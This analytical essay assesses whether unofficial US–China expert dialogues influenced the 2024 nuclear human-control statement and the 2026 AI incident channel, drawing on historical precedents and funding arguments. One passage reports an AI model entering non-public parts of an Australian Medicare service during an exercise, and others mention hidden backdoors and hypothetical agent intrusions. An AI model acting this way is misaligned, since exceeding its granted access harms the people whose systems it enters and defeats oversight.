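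Hass was not in government in 2024, and someone who runs a dialogue is likely to think that more preparation would have helped. Preparation would not have settled the dispute over chips, but officials who knew about it in advance could have agreed to leave it aside and looked for a narrower subject they could agree on. The leaders had asked them only to talk about the risks of AI, which gave them no specific result to work towards.

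The failure also suggests that Track II had little influence on how officials prepared for the talks. By May 2024 the Brookings–Tsinghua group had been meeting for more than four years. That April, Hass and Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, had published the article *Laying the Groundwork for US-China AI Dialogue*, so advice from well-connected people was public five weeks before the talks. By Hass's account, the officials still went in unprepared, so the advice either did not reach the right people or did not persuade them.

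### Human control over nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported afterwards that the leaders had agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such statement by the two countries, but it had no legal force and no means of verification.

Shanahan told NPR that the statement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". He took part in such dialogues, so his remark is good evidence that experts discussed the idea for years before the leaders adopted it. It is weaker evidence of what officials did with those discussions, because he left the military in 2020 and has reason to value work he put time into. His published remarks do not identify any paper, briefing or official that conveyed the idea to either president.

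The idea was also public well before 2024. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The American, British and French governments made a version of this promise in 2022. In the autumn of 2023 the South China Morning Post reported that Biden and Xi would agree at Woodside not to let AI control nuclear warheads, but they announced no such agreement. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said publicly that Washington would welcome a matching statement from China and Russia.

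American negotiators therefore had a clear policy and were asking China to adopt it. They did not need a Track II group to supply the idea. If the dialogues made a difference, they did so by making the Chinese government more willing to agree.

The wording of the Lima statement may help explain how China came to agree to it. The three Western governments had promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, while the Lima statement covers only the decision itself. If an AI system analysed radar data and wrongly reported that missiles were on their way, and a president then ordered a launch, the Lima statement would be satisfied because a human made the decision, even though the AI system had informed it. In September 2024 about 60 countries endorsed a document on military AI in Seoul that used the broader wording. China did not endorse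 it, but Xi accepted the narrower wording two months later.

China may have had other objections to the Seoul document, but the narrower wording probably made the Lima statement easier to accept. Participants in a dialogue could have learned this from their Chinese counterparts and told American officials. An unpublished memo in which they did so before Lima would be strong evidence for Shanahan's claim. The wording itself is weak evidence because the American commission had proposed very similar language in 2021.

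China also gave up little by making the statement. The Communist Party keeps tight control over nuclear weapons, and China's leaders had no known plan to let a machine launch them. This weakens the argument that experts had to persuade them, but it does not explain why they waited so long. China had been avoiding commitments that looked like nuclear arms control, and its leaders may have needed assurance that a sentence about AI would not lead to demands for inspections. They could reasonably have sought that assurance in either unofficial meetings or meetings between diplomats.

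*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, gives another explanation, describing the Lima statement as a product of the official talks in Geneva six months earlier. But Reuters reported after Lima that the Geneva talks had probably not dealt with decisions on nuclear weapons. If that is right, the Geneva talks contributed little beyond showing both governments that they could discuss AI.

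There is better evidence that a dialogue helped with another Biden-era agreement. China had cut off talks between the two militaries after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, told NPR that the government had floated ideas in Track II dialogues about how the talks might resume, including at what level and on what topics. Officials then returned the subject to formal channels, and Biden and Xi restored the military talks at Woodside.

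Beran was responsible for the policy and can say exactly what officials tried out, so her account is much stronger evidence than a participant's general claim of influence. But she now has a stake in the dialogues, because she is the incoming president of the National Committee, which runs several of them. The ideas in her example came from the government, which used the unofficial meetings to test them before making an offer. Both presidents wanted a successful summit, so they would probably have restored the military talks without the dialogues, though perhaps more slowly.

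### The official talks of 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later a Chinese spokesperson confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to government talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, called talks on "AI protocols" one of the three most important achievements of the visit. He said the aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, and that the talks could begin within four to eight weeks.

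The AI talks that the presidents promised in May began about 18 weeks later, as part of a trade negotiation. On 7 September, when a reporter asked about rumours that talks were coming, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that the two sides were in contact about AI (邵 and 冯, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*, 2026). On 20 September, three days before Xi arrived in Washington, Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York for a day of talks (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). China's commerce ministry later said that the first AI dialogue had taken place during this round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

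Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published their results on 26 September. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), they agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, concludes that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating.

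Despite years of work on a shared glossary, the two governments used different terms for the subject of their talks. China called the new channel the AI Dialogue. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. China's announcement still used "artificial intelligence".

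The two governments also described the purpose of the talks differently. On 28 September, a Chinese spokesperson called them part of a relationship of "strategic stability" (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)), a phrase China used, as in the nuclear dialogues, for relations between the two countries as a whole. Bessent stressed more specific tasks. On 10 November, he told a National Committee audience in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human judgement. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

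The governments had still not said who would staff the AI incident channel, which incidents they would report, or how a government should respond to an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes these gaps and cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. For example, if an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital network, officials in Washington would have to decide whether the event was serious enough to report, and officials in Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe them.

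It is unclear whether the November round of the AI Dialogue took place. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a regional economic summit, amid new disputes over American restrictions on AI chips (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They discussed AI, but their meeting was not a working session of the AI Dialogue, and no decisions from such a session are publicly known.

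The leaders did reach one understanding on AI, according to Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in any military decisions AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters report in AsiaOne, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 statement because it covers conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones. But Bessent was speaking in a television interview, where he also described the understanding more narrowly, as a rule against launching a major operation without a human involved. That version could leave out most wartime targeting decisions.

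Trump was less definite. He said he and Xi thought guardrails for AI were a good thing, at least at a minimal level. When a reporter asked what "minimal" meant, he answered that they had not gone into definitions (B.T.'s *Trump* (2026)). The Euronews headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests they still disagreed about how far international rules should go.

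### Where the AI incident channel came from

Experts had proposed something like the AI incident channel before the governments agreed to it. Xiao Qian wrote in an article published on 12 May 2026, the day before Trump arrived in Beijing, that a broad framework for cooperation was unrealistic. She recommended narrow measures, including communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents, and warned that one side might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Two days later, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed mechanisms for incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning. The Venice scientists had recommended incident reporting in 2024, though as part of a system for many countries.

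Comparing the main proposals with what officials later announced gives a mixed picture:

| Unofficial proposal | Where it came from | Official counterpart by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication about AI incidents | Articles by Xiao and Cai, May 2026 | AI incident channel |
| Official talks on methods of testing models | Digital economy dialogue, October 2025 | On the agenda that Bessent described, but not in China's summary |
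| No cyberattacks on AI data centres | Digital economy dialogue, October 2025 | None in the September announcements |
| Dialogue on loss of control, led by AI companies and safety experts | Digital economy dialogue, October 2025 | None in the September announcements |

The closest match is with the articles, which Xiao and Cai wrote on their own behalf and not as the output of a dialogue. Xiao had probably discussed incident communication with Americans in the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings, but the participants in the digital economy dialogue left it out of the detailed list of AI measures they agreed on only seven months earlier.

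The wording is also weak evidence of influence. China announced a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents, which is almost the phrase that *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* uses in its English summary of Xiao's article. But it is also the obvious way to describe such a mechanism, and the idea was already familiar. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and many people have since suggested one for each new source of danger. The India–Pakistan agreement on missile tests is weak evidence for the same reason, because it also adopted a familiar measure.

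The influence could also have run the other way. Chinese foreign-policy experts often know what officials are considering, and Xiao's article appeared while her government was preparing for a summit with AI on the agenda. She may have been giving advice, testing American reactions or preparing Chinese readers for a decision officials had already made.

Both governments wanted to talk because they were alarmed by what new AI models could do in cyberattacks. In May, Bessent gave the spread of powerful models to non-state actors as his reason for the talks. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which is tied to the Ministry of State Security, cited Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of how fast AI was advancing and warned that loss of control could cause security problems in several areas at once. Hass said in the summer that AI's ability to strengthen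 cyberattacks on critical infrastructure was among the issues that most concerned the two sides. OpenAI also disclosed an actual intrusion, in which one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June.

Track II participants may have spread this alarm, but officials could have learned about it from many other sources, including their own intelligence agencies and the companies that made the models. Alarm also does not explain very well why the governments chose an incident channel. A government that feared terrorists would use powerful models would want to control who could get them, and an incident channel does not do that.

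A reported AI error involving a Chinese ship could have given the governments a more specific reason for the channel, since one side might need to explain such an event quickly. The report alone does not show that the error influenced the negotiators; someone who took part in the talks would have to say that it came up.

The summit calendar explains the timing best. Trump and Xi planned to meet four times in 2026. Hass pointed out in the Brookings podcast that the leaders had created an expectation of progress by announcing AI talks in May, when they knew they would meet again in September. The first official session took place in the last few days before the September meeting. The two governments had similarly settled the 2015 cyber commitment just before an earlier visit by Xi.

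The need for a summit result also helps explain why the two governments chose an incident channel. The leaders could announce it as something new, and it did not limit what either country could build. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead in AI, which ruled out more demanding measures. Sacks was hoping for even less that month, a signal from both governments that they needed to work together on AI safety. A group of American AI companies had just called for a global agreement to slow the development of the most advanced systems, and Sacks said the proposal had been poorly received in China.

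The officials' account does not mention the dialogues. Bessent said that Trump had directed the talks on "super intelligence", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A cabinet secretary has an obvious reason to credit the president, so this is weak evidence about where the idea came from. The venue is better evidence, because Bessent and He Lifeng usually negotiate about trade, while much of the unofficial work on AI, including the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, has involved security specialists. The digital economy dialogue had participants closer to the trade officials, but it had not proposed an incident channel.

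The change in political conditions is also easier to see than any change in the experts' work. Earlier in 2026, Li wrote in China Focus that no bilateral framework on AI had followed the presidents' meeting in South Korea, and that there might not be one under Trump. By then, the Brookings–Tsinghua group had been meeting for more than six years, and the digital economy group had already asked for official talks. The governments agreed to such talks only when their leaders wanted something to announce and had become more worried about AI.

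### How far each claim holds

The evidence for the two claims is strong at some of the five steps from output to policy and almost absent at others.

| Step | Nuclear statement, November 2024 | AI incident channel, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue produced an output | Probable: a participant reports years of discussion, but no distinctive text is public | Uncertain: individual participants published the idea, but the 2025 joint text omitted it |
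| It reached officials | Probable: many participants were former officials or close to the state | Probable in China, where the idea was public before the summit; uncertain in the United States |
| Officials considered it | Possible: no document or official testimony | Possible: no document or official testimony |
| The governments adopted it | They adopted the same idea, which was already American policy | They adopted a similar idea, which had well-known precedents |
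| The governments carried it out | Unverifiable, and neither was known to plan otherwise | Not yet shown: no public rules for staffing, reporting or response |

On this evidence, Shanahan's claim that the 2024 statement was "only possible" because of Track II is very probably too strong. The American government had already made the commitment itself and had asked China to match it, and China gave up little by agreeing. Without the dialogues, Biden and Xi would probably still have made such a statement, although perhaps not as early as Lima. But it is plausible that years of discussion convinced some Chinese experts that the proposal was not a trap, and that those experts told their government so.

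The case for influence in 2026 is weaker. Trump and Xi would very probably have begun official talks on AI that year without any unofficial dialogue, because concern about the technology was growing and they needed topics for four summits. They would probably also have agreed on some way to report incidents, since it was the easiest practical measure available. The dialogues may have influenced the agenda of the talks more. The participants in the digital economy dialogue had asked, in a dated joint text, for official discussions of testing methods a year before Bessent listed that subject. But testing was already a standard topic in AI safety, and Bessent would also have heard about it from American companies and officials.

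## What the record implies for AI risk dialogues

In most of the earlier cases, as in the two US–China AI agreements, a dialogue may have supplied an idea or some wording, but leaders had their own reasons to act. The main cases compare as follows, with time measured from the first known unofficial work to the official decision.

| Case | Content | Route | Time taken | Strength of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
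| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Argument against missile defence | Scientists whom Soviet leaders trusted | 8 years | Uncertain |
| Seismic stations in Kazakhstan, 1986 | Monitoring project | Scientist close to Gorbachev | 10 months | Strong for the project, weak for later treaties |
| Oslo agreement, 1993 | Draft text | Academics, then officials | 8 months | Strong for text and timing |
| Definition of preventive diplomacy, 2001 | Wording | Expert council | Nearly 2½ years from the draft | Strong for wording, with little effect on policy |
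| Geneva Accord, 2003 | Complete draft agreement | Former ministers | Never adopted | Fair for public pressure on Sharon |
| "Peaceful rise", 2003–2005 | Official message | State-run think tank | 2 years | Strong that it reached Washington, weak for policy |
| India–Pakistan missile-test notice, 2005 | Familiar measure | Regional workshops | Several years | Weak |
| Beijing and Hawaii nuclear talks, 2004–2019 | Information | Briefings and officials in the room | Soon after each meeting | Strong that it reached US officials, weak for policy |
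| Five-power nuclear glossary, 2015 | Experience of defining terms | Scientists' glossary | 7 years from publication | Fair |
| Anti-spam practices, 2011 | Technical advice | Industry bodies | About 2 years | Weak |
| Commitment on commercial hacking, 2015 | Possibly a distinction between kinds of spying | Track 1.5 talks | 6 years | Weak |
| Return of US–China military talks, 2023 | Officials' own trial proposals | Track II as a testing ground | About 15 months at most | Fair |
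| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Idea | Experts with government contacts | Up to 5 years | Weak to fair |
| AI incident channel, 2026 | Idea | Articles by dialogue participants | 4 months | Weak |

### Which outputs governments used

Governments most readily adopted wording from the dialogues for work they had already begun, such as the definition of preventive diplomacy. They also received plenty of information about their rivals, since officials can listen without the other side's consent, but they did not always act on it. Governments often adopted small procedures, but most of these were so familiar that the dialogues deserve little credit.

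Governments rarely adopted proposals that needed permanent staff or limited what they could build. Experts supported risk reduction centres in both South Asia and the Asia-Pacific, but neither region has one. The ABM Treaty did impose strict limits, but Soviet leaders might have signed it without the scientists' advice.

Oslo, the seismic stations and the AI incident channel each took less than a year, and in all three leaders already wanted a result. The full record of unofficial dialogues is probably worse than this list, because failures are less likely to become known.

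### Where AI differs from earlier subjects

Private companies build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, whereas the American and Soviet governments owned the missiles that the Pugwash scientists discussed. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (June 2026), the expertise in building and testing frontier models is concentrated in small teams inside those companies. Some outputs of AI dialogues should therefore be easier to use, because a company can change how it tests a model or reports a failure without waiting for a treaty. Developers in the United States and China have already made voluntary safety commitments, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025).

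But AI companies have less freedom to cooperate than the email companies that fought spam. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws, and gave selected organisations access so they could protect their systems. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that none of these organisations was Chinese and that Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June the US government restricted foreign access to the model. Companies might still agree on how to report incidents, but they are unlikely to share their best models.

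AI also changes quickly between dialogue meetings. McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that models are doubling in capability every four months. The Brookings–Tsinghua group has met about every seven months. At McGuire's rate, models become about 3.4 times as capable between meetings. This figure is rough because capability has no single unit. Still, a list of dangerous capabilities could be out of date before officials read it. A procedure for who calls whom, and how soon, would last longer.

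Rapid change also helps dialogues by alarming leaders more often. MacCarthy and Schonander call the Mythos announcement the turning point in the effort to restart official talks. A group with a draft ready that April could have made better use of leaders' alarm than one that started writing afterwards.

Safety research can help a rival, which makes technical exchange harder. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, without helping the Soviet Union build better bombs. But some AI safety methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, also make models more useful. Bucknall and colleagues add that joint work could help one side catch up, reveal secrets about other technology, or let a partner hide a backdoor in shared software.

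They judge that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification methods and shared protocols than on evaluations (tests of what a model can do) or research infrastructure. Two of them work for the Safe AI Forum, which convenes unofficial AI dialogues, so those two have some reason to be optimistic about cooperation. Even so, they rank evaluations as a harder area for cooperation, which is awkward for the official talks because Bessent has put testing methods on the agenda.

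Asia Society suggests that testing whether AI models can help people build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons may be the easiest technical subject to start with, since neither government wants such help to spread. Bucknall and colleagues warn that these tests involve secret information. Both can be right if the two sides in a dialogue discuss which dangers to test for and how to organise the work, but keep their test questions to themselves.

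Verification is much less developed for AI than it was for missiles. A satellite could photograph a missile silo, but it can't show what a company is training in a data centre. In April 2025 Bucknall and colleagues wrote that methods for checking how much computing power a developer uses were still at an early stage. McGuire, who led US–China AI policy in Biden's White House, thinks any agreement that limited China's AI development would be impossible to verify. The lack of reliable verification rules out strict limits for now, but it gives unofficial scientists a useful problem to work on, as seismology did. If experts from both countries develop a method together, both countries are more likely to trust it. Publishing the code and paying outsiders to find faults would reduce the risk of a hidden backdoor.

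Neither government has a single agency in charge of frontier AI. The American body that knows the most about testing these models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), relies on voluntary agreements with companies and cannot stop a release. Bessent leads the talks with a small staff from a department that has had little to do with AI. In China, internet regulators, industrial planners, security ministries and the armed forces all have a role in AI policy. Asia Society notes that the foreign and commerce ministries can negotiate but cannot direct these bodies.

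A dialogue's output is therefore more likely to reach an official who lacks either the authority to act on it or the expertise to understand it. Turnover makes this worse. In April 2026, for example, the White House forced out CAISI's new director after four days. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov could get a project approved through Gorbachev, but a Chinese scientist with a proposal on model testing may have to persuade several agencies or find a way to reach Xi's closest aides.

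### What unofficial talks can add to official ones

Until 2026, unofficial groups could justify their AI dialogues as a way to keep up a conversation that the two governments were not having. Now that official talks have begun, these groups need to do something that officials can't easily do themselves.

The most obvious task is to define an incident. The American and Chinese announcements of September, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), do not define the term. Bucknall and colleagues set out what a reporting standard would need to specify, including the type and size of event that requires a report, the information to share, and who should receive it. An unofficial group of engineers and former officials could draft these rules and test them on invented cases. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI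 safety* that experts see agreed communication protocols as promising despite the mistrust.

The situation is similar to when the ASEAN Regional Forum used CSCAP's definition, since the governments have committed to something they have not yet worked out. But the Forum's ministers had asked for work on preventive diplomacy, while neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly asked outsiders to help design the AI incident channel.

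Unofficial groups can also supply technical experts. McGuire says the United States sent technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks while China sent diplomats, and MacCarthy and Schonander say the same. Asia Society says generalists staffed the Geneva channel. Whichever account is right, at least one delegation lacked the expertise to discuss models in detail. Asia Society thinks Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi, who have no authority to negotiate, are the most likely source of the working-level knowledge and trust that the official talks will need. American officials have not yet engaged seriously with them.

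Good unofficial talks do not guarantee that official ones will continue. Well-connected American and Chinese experts discussed AI in Thailand in the same week as the Geneva meeting, as DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes, but the official talks still ended after one meeting.

Experts disagree about how much the official talks should attempt. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two governments to exchange methods without bargaining. They see the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a model, because each government already intended to keep humans in control and they negotiated only when and where to say so. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander thought it unrealistic to hope for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines. They were about half right, since two months later the governments agreed to create the incident channel but announced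 no red lines.

McGuire doubts that the nuclear statement can be repeated, since he thinks there is no other military use of AI that both governments would willingly give up. The Shenzhen understanding is consistent with his view, because keeping humans involved in military decisions does not require either side to give up any use of AI.

Unofficial groups will therefore probably be most useful on details that officials need and on subjects that officials have not yet taken up. Bessent expects more such subjects to emerge. He told an audience in New York that as the technology advances, "so will the need to engage in new areas of risk management", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

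### The chance of adoption, in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows why even a good dialogue usually fails to change policy. Suppose a dialogue has a 0.7 chance of producing a usable output. If it does, the output has a 0.5 chance of reaching an official with authority, who has a 0.4 chance of considering it seriously. The government then has a 0.2 chance of adopting it. The chance of all four is

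0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.028, or 2.8 percent

If a political opening raised the last figure to 0.6, the result would triple to 8.4 percent. Organisers and funders have little influence over the last figure, but they can improve the first two.

| Change | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| Better drafting raises the chance of a usable output to 0.9 | 3.6% |
| Better contacts raise the chance of reaching the right official to 0.8 | 4.5% |
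| Both improvements | 5.8% |
| Political opening only | 8.4% |
| Both improvements and a political opening | 17.3% |

A funder can pay for technical staff to improve the draft and require briefings in both capitals. Organisers may also make serious consideration more likely by asking officials to comment on drafts, as CSCAP did. A funder can keep some money ready for a diplomatic opening, since nobody outside government can create one on demand. Singer (2026), who convenes unofficial AI dialogues, argued in May that 2026 was a much better time for US–China AI diplomacy than 2024. If he was right, a finished draft was more useful in 2026 than it would have been in 2024.

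The chance of adoption overstates a dialogue's effect, because governments would sometimes have done the same thing anyway. This is more likely during an opening, when leaders are looking for something to agree on. Suppose they would have acted anyway in 3 out of 10 adoptions at ordinary times and in 7 out of 10 during an opening. The chance that the dialogue changes policy is then 2.8 percent × 0.7, or about 2.0 percent, at ordinary times and 8.4 percent × 0.3, or about 2.5 percent, during an opening. The opening triples the chance of adoption but raises the chance that the dialogue changes policy by less than a third.

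Organisers who want to change policy should therefore work on what hurried officials would not produce themselves. In 2026 the governments would probably have thought of an incident channel on their own, but they might not write a good definition of an incident.

### The Founders Pledge case for funding

Founders Pledge, a non-profit organisation that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has made the most detailed public case for funding these dialogues. It has made or advised on grants to several, including $100,000 for the Brookings AI dialogue and $200,000 for the Pacific Forum nuclear talks, and it puts the usual cost at $100,000 to $300,000 a session. It argues that governments control far more money than philanthropists do, so a small grant that shifts government priorities can have a large effect. A dialogue can influence two governments at once, and it is one of the few ways a foreign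 donor can influence policy in China.

Its historical evidence is mixed. One of its main examples is the 1963 test ban. The Soviet Union objected to inspectors on its territory, and Pugwash scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations instead. Glenn Seaborg, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission and was not a Pugwash member, thought the idea had helped to loosen the Soviet position. His view is good testimony that the proposal reached officials and affected the talks. But the governments never used the stations, and they reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, which the stations would have monitored.

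Other examples are weaker. Founders Pledge repeats the claim that Herbert Kelman's workshops led to the Oslo agreement, for which Rouhana found no clear evidence, and the claim that Track II talks led to the Iran nuclear deal, which Jones doubted. It does warn that self-promotion makes such claims hard to evaluate. Founders Pledge also says that mediation is 1.2 times as effective when official and unofficial efforts are combined, but the passage it quotes from Böhmelt reports a gain of about 20 percentage points. A rise from 40 to 60 percent, for example, would make mediation 1.5 times as effective. This error matters little because Founders Pledge rightly calls the statistics weak evidence.

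Its most interesting evidence comes from 2020, when some Chinese officers apparently feared an American attack in the South China Sea. A former US policymaker, then at the Defense Department, told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials had sent warnings through Track II and Track 1.5 dialogues. The warnings reached the department's leaders, who used an official telephone link to tell their Chinese counterparts that no attack was coming.

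This account is specific, but it comes from one anonymous witness, though one in a position to know. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa's *Peril* says that intelligence reports prompted General Mark Milley's reassuring call to his Chinese counterpart that October. American leaders may therefore have learned of the fear in more than one way, but a second warning could have made the first more believable. This example is also the most relevant to the AI incident channel, because unofficial contacts could tell officials that they need to use it.

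Founders Pledge's advice on comfort deserves less weight. Good hotels, business-class flights and evening drinks may, as it suggests, attract senior people and encourage frank conversation, but much of the support for this comes from interviews with organisers and participants, who benefit from the comforts. A funder could test it cheaply by comparing attendance at plainer and more luxurious meetings.

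The report says it has only partly validated its theories, and it does not credit Pugwash with inspiring Henry Kissinger's opening to China, although a historian has suggested a connection. Founders Pledge's fundraising material makes stronger claims. Its *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025) describes the fund as a way to scale up "proven backchannel diplomacy initiatives". On a separate page about its impact, Founders Pledge lists the return of Pacific Forum's nuclear talks to in-person meetings. The grant may well have made those meetings possible, but they are not evidence that policy changed.

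Funding dialogues can be worthwhile even if they rarely change policy. Four sessions at $200,000 each would cost $800,000. At the invented 2.0 percent chance of changing policy, each change would cost about $41 million on average. With both of the organisers' improvements and an opening, the chance would rise to about 5.2 percent and the cost would fall to about $15 million. Either cost would be low if the change prevented a war, but high if it only added a vague sentence to a communiqué. Founders Pledge has therefore made a reasonable case for betting on dialogues with a specific subject and a plan for reaching officials, though it has not shown that such dialogues usually work.

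### Signs of transfer to record in advance

Organisers and funders could learn much more from the next few years if they wrote down now what would count as success. They would also need to keep a dated copy of every proposal, including those they expect to fail, and set a deadline for judging the results. If a text has to stay confidential, an independent archive could hold it. Organisers could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, to prove that the text had not changed.

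| Sign | What to record now | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Each proposal and the official texts of September 2026 | Official rules repeat an unusual detail | Official rules call for prompt warnings |
| Access | Which offices received the proposal, and when | An official draft changes soon afterwards in the way proposed | An organiser says that officials were interested |
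| People | Participants and the posts they already hold | An official says a participant got a post because of the dialogue | A government appoints an obvious candidate |
| Testimony | Officials to interview later | An official with no tie to the dialogue remembers changing a clause | An official praises the dialogue in general terms |
| Company practice | What each company already does | Companies in both countries adopt the same new practice and cite the dialogue | Companies continue an existing practice |

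Asia Society plans to watch whether China includes Zeng Yi in its delegation, as a sign of how Beijing will approach the talks. His inclusion would be weak evidence of transfer. He runs a Beijing institute on AI safety and has served on a UN advisory body on AI, so China would have good reason to choose him even if he had never attended an unofficial dialogue.

Wording would be a better test of influence. Suppose a group proposes in early 2027 that each government alert the other within 12 hours of learning that an AI agent has entered a network in the other's country without permission. The September announcements contain neither a deadline nor this definition of a reportable incident. If the official rules later include both, and officials had not drafted them before receiving the proposal, the dialogue very probably supplied them. If officials had already settled on 12 hours, the matching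 deadline would not be evidence that the dialogue influenced them.

The group should also decide what would count as failure. It might make 20 proposals and set the end of 2028 as its deadline. If the governments publish rules for the channel by then and use none of the proposals' distinctive details, that would be fairly good evidence that the proposals had little influence on the text. If they publish no rules, the group could still ask officials whether they used the proposals in practice, but it should not count their silence as a success.
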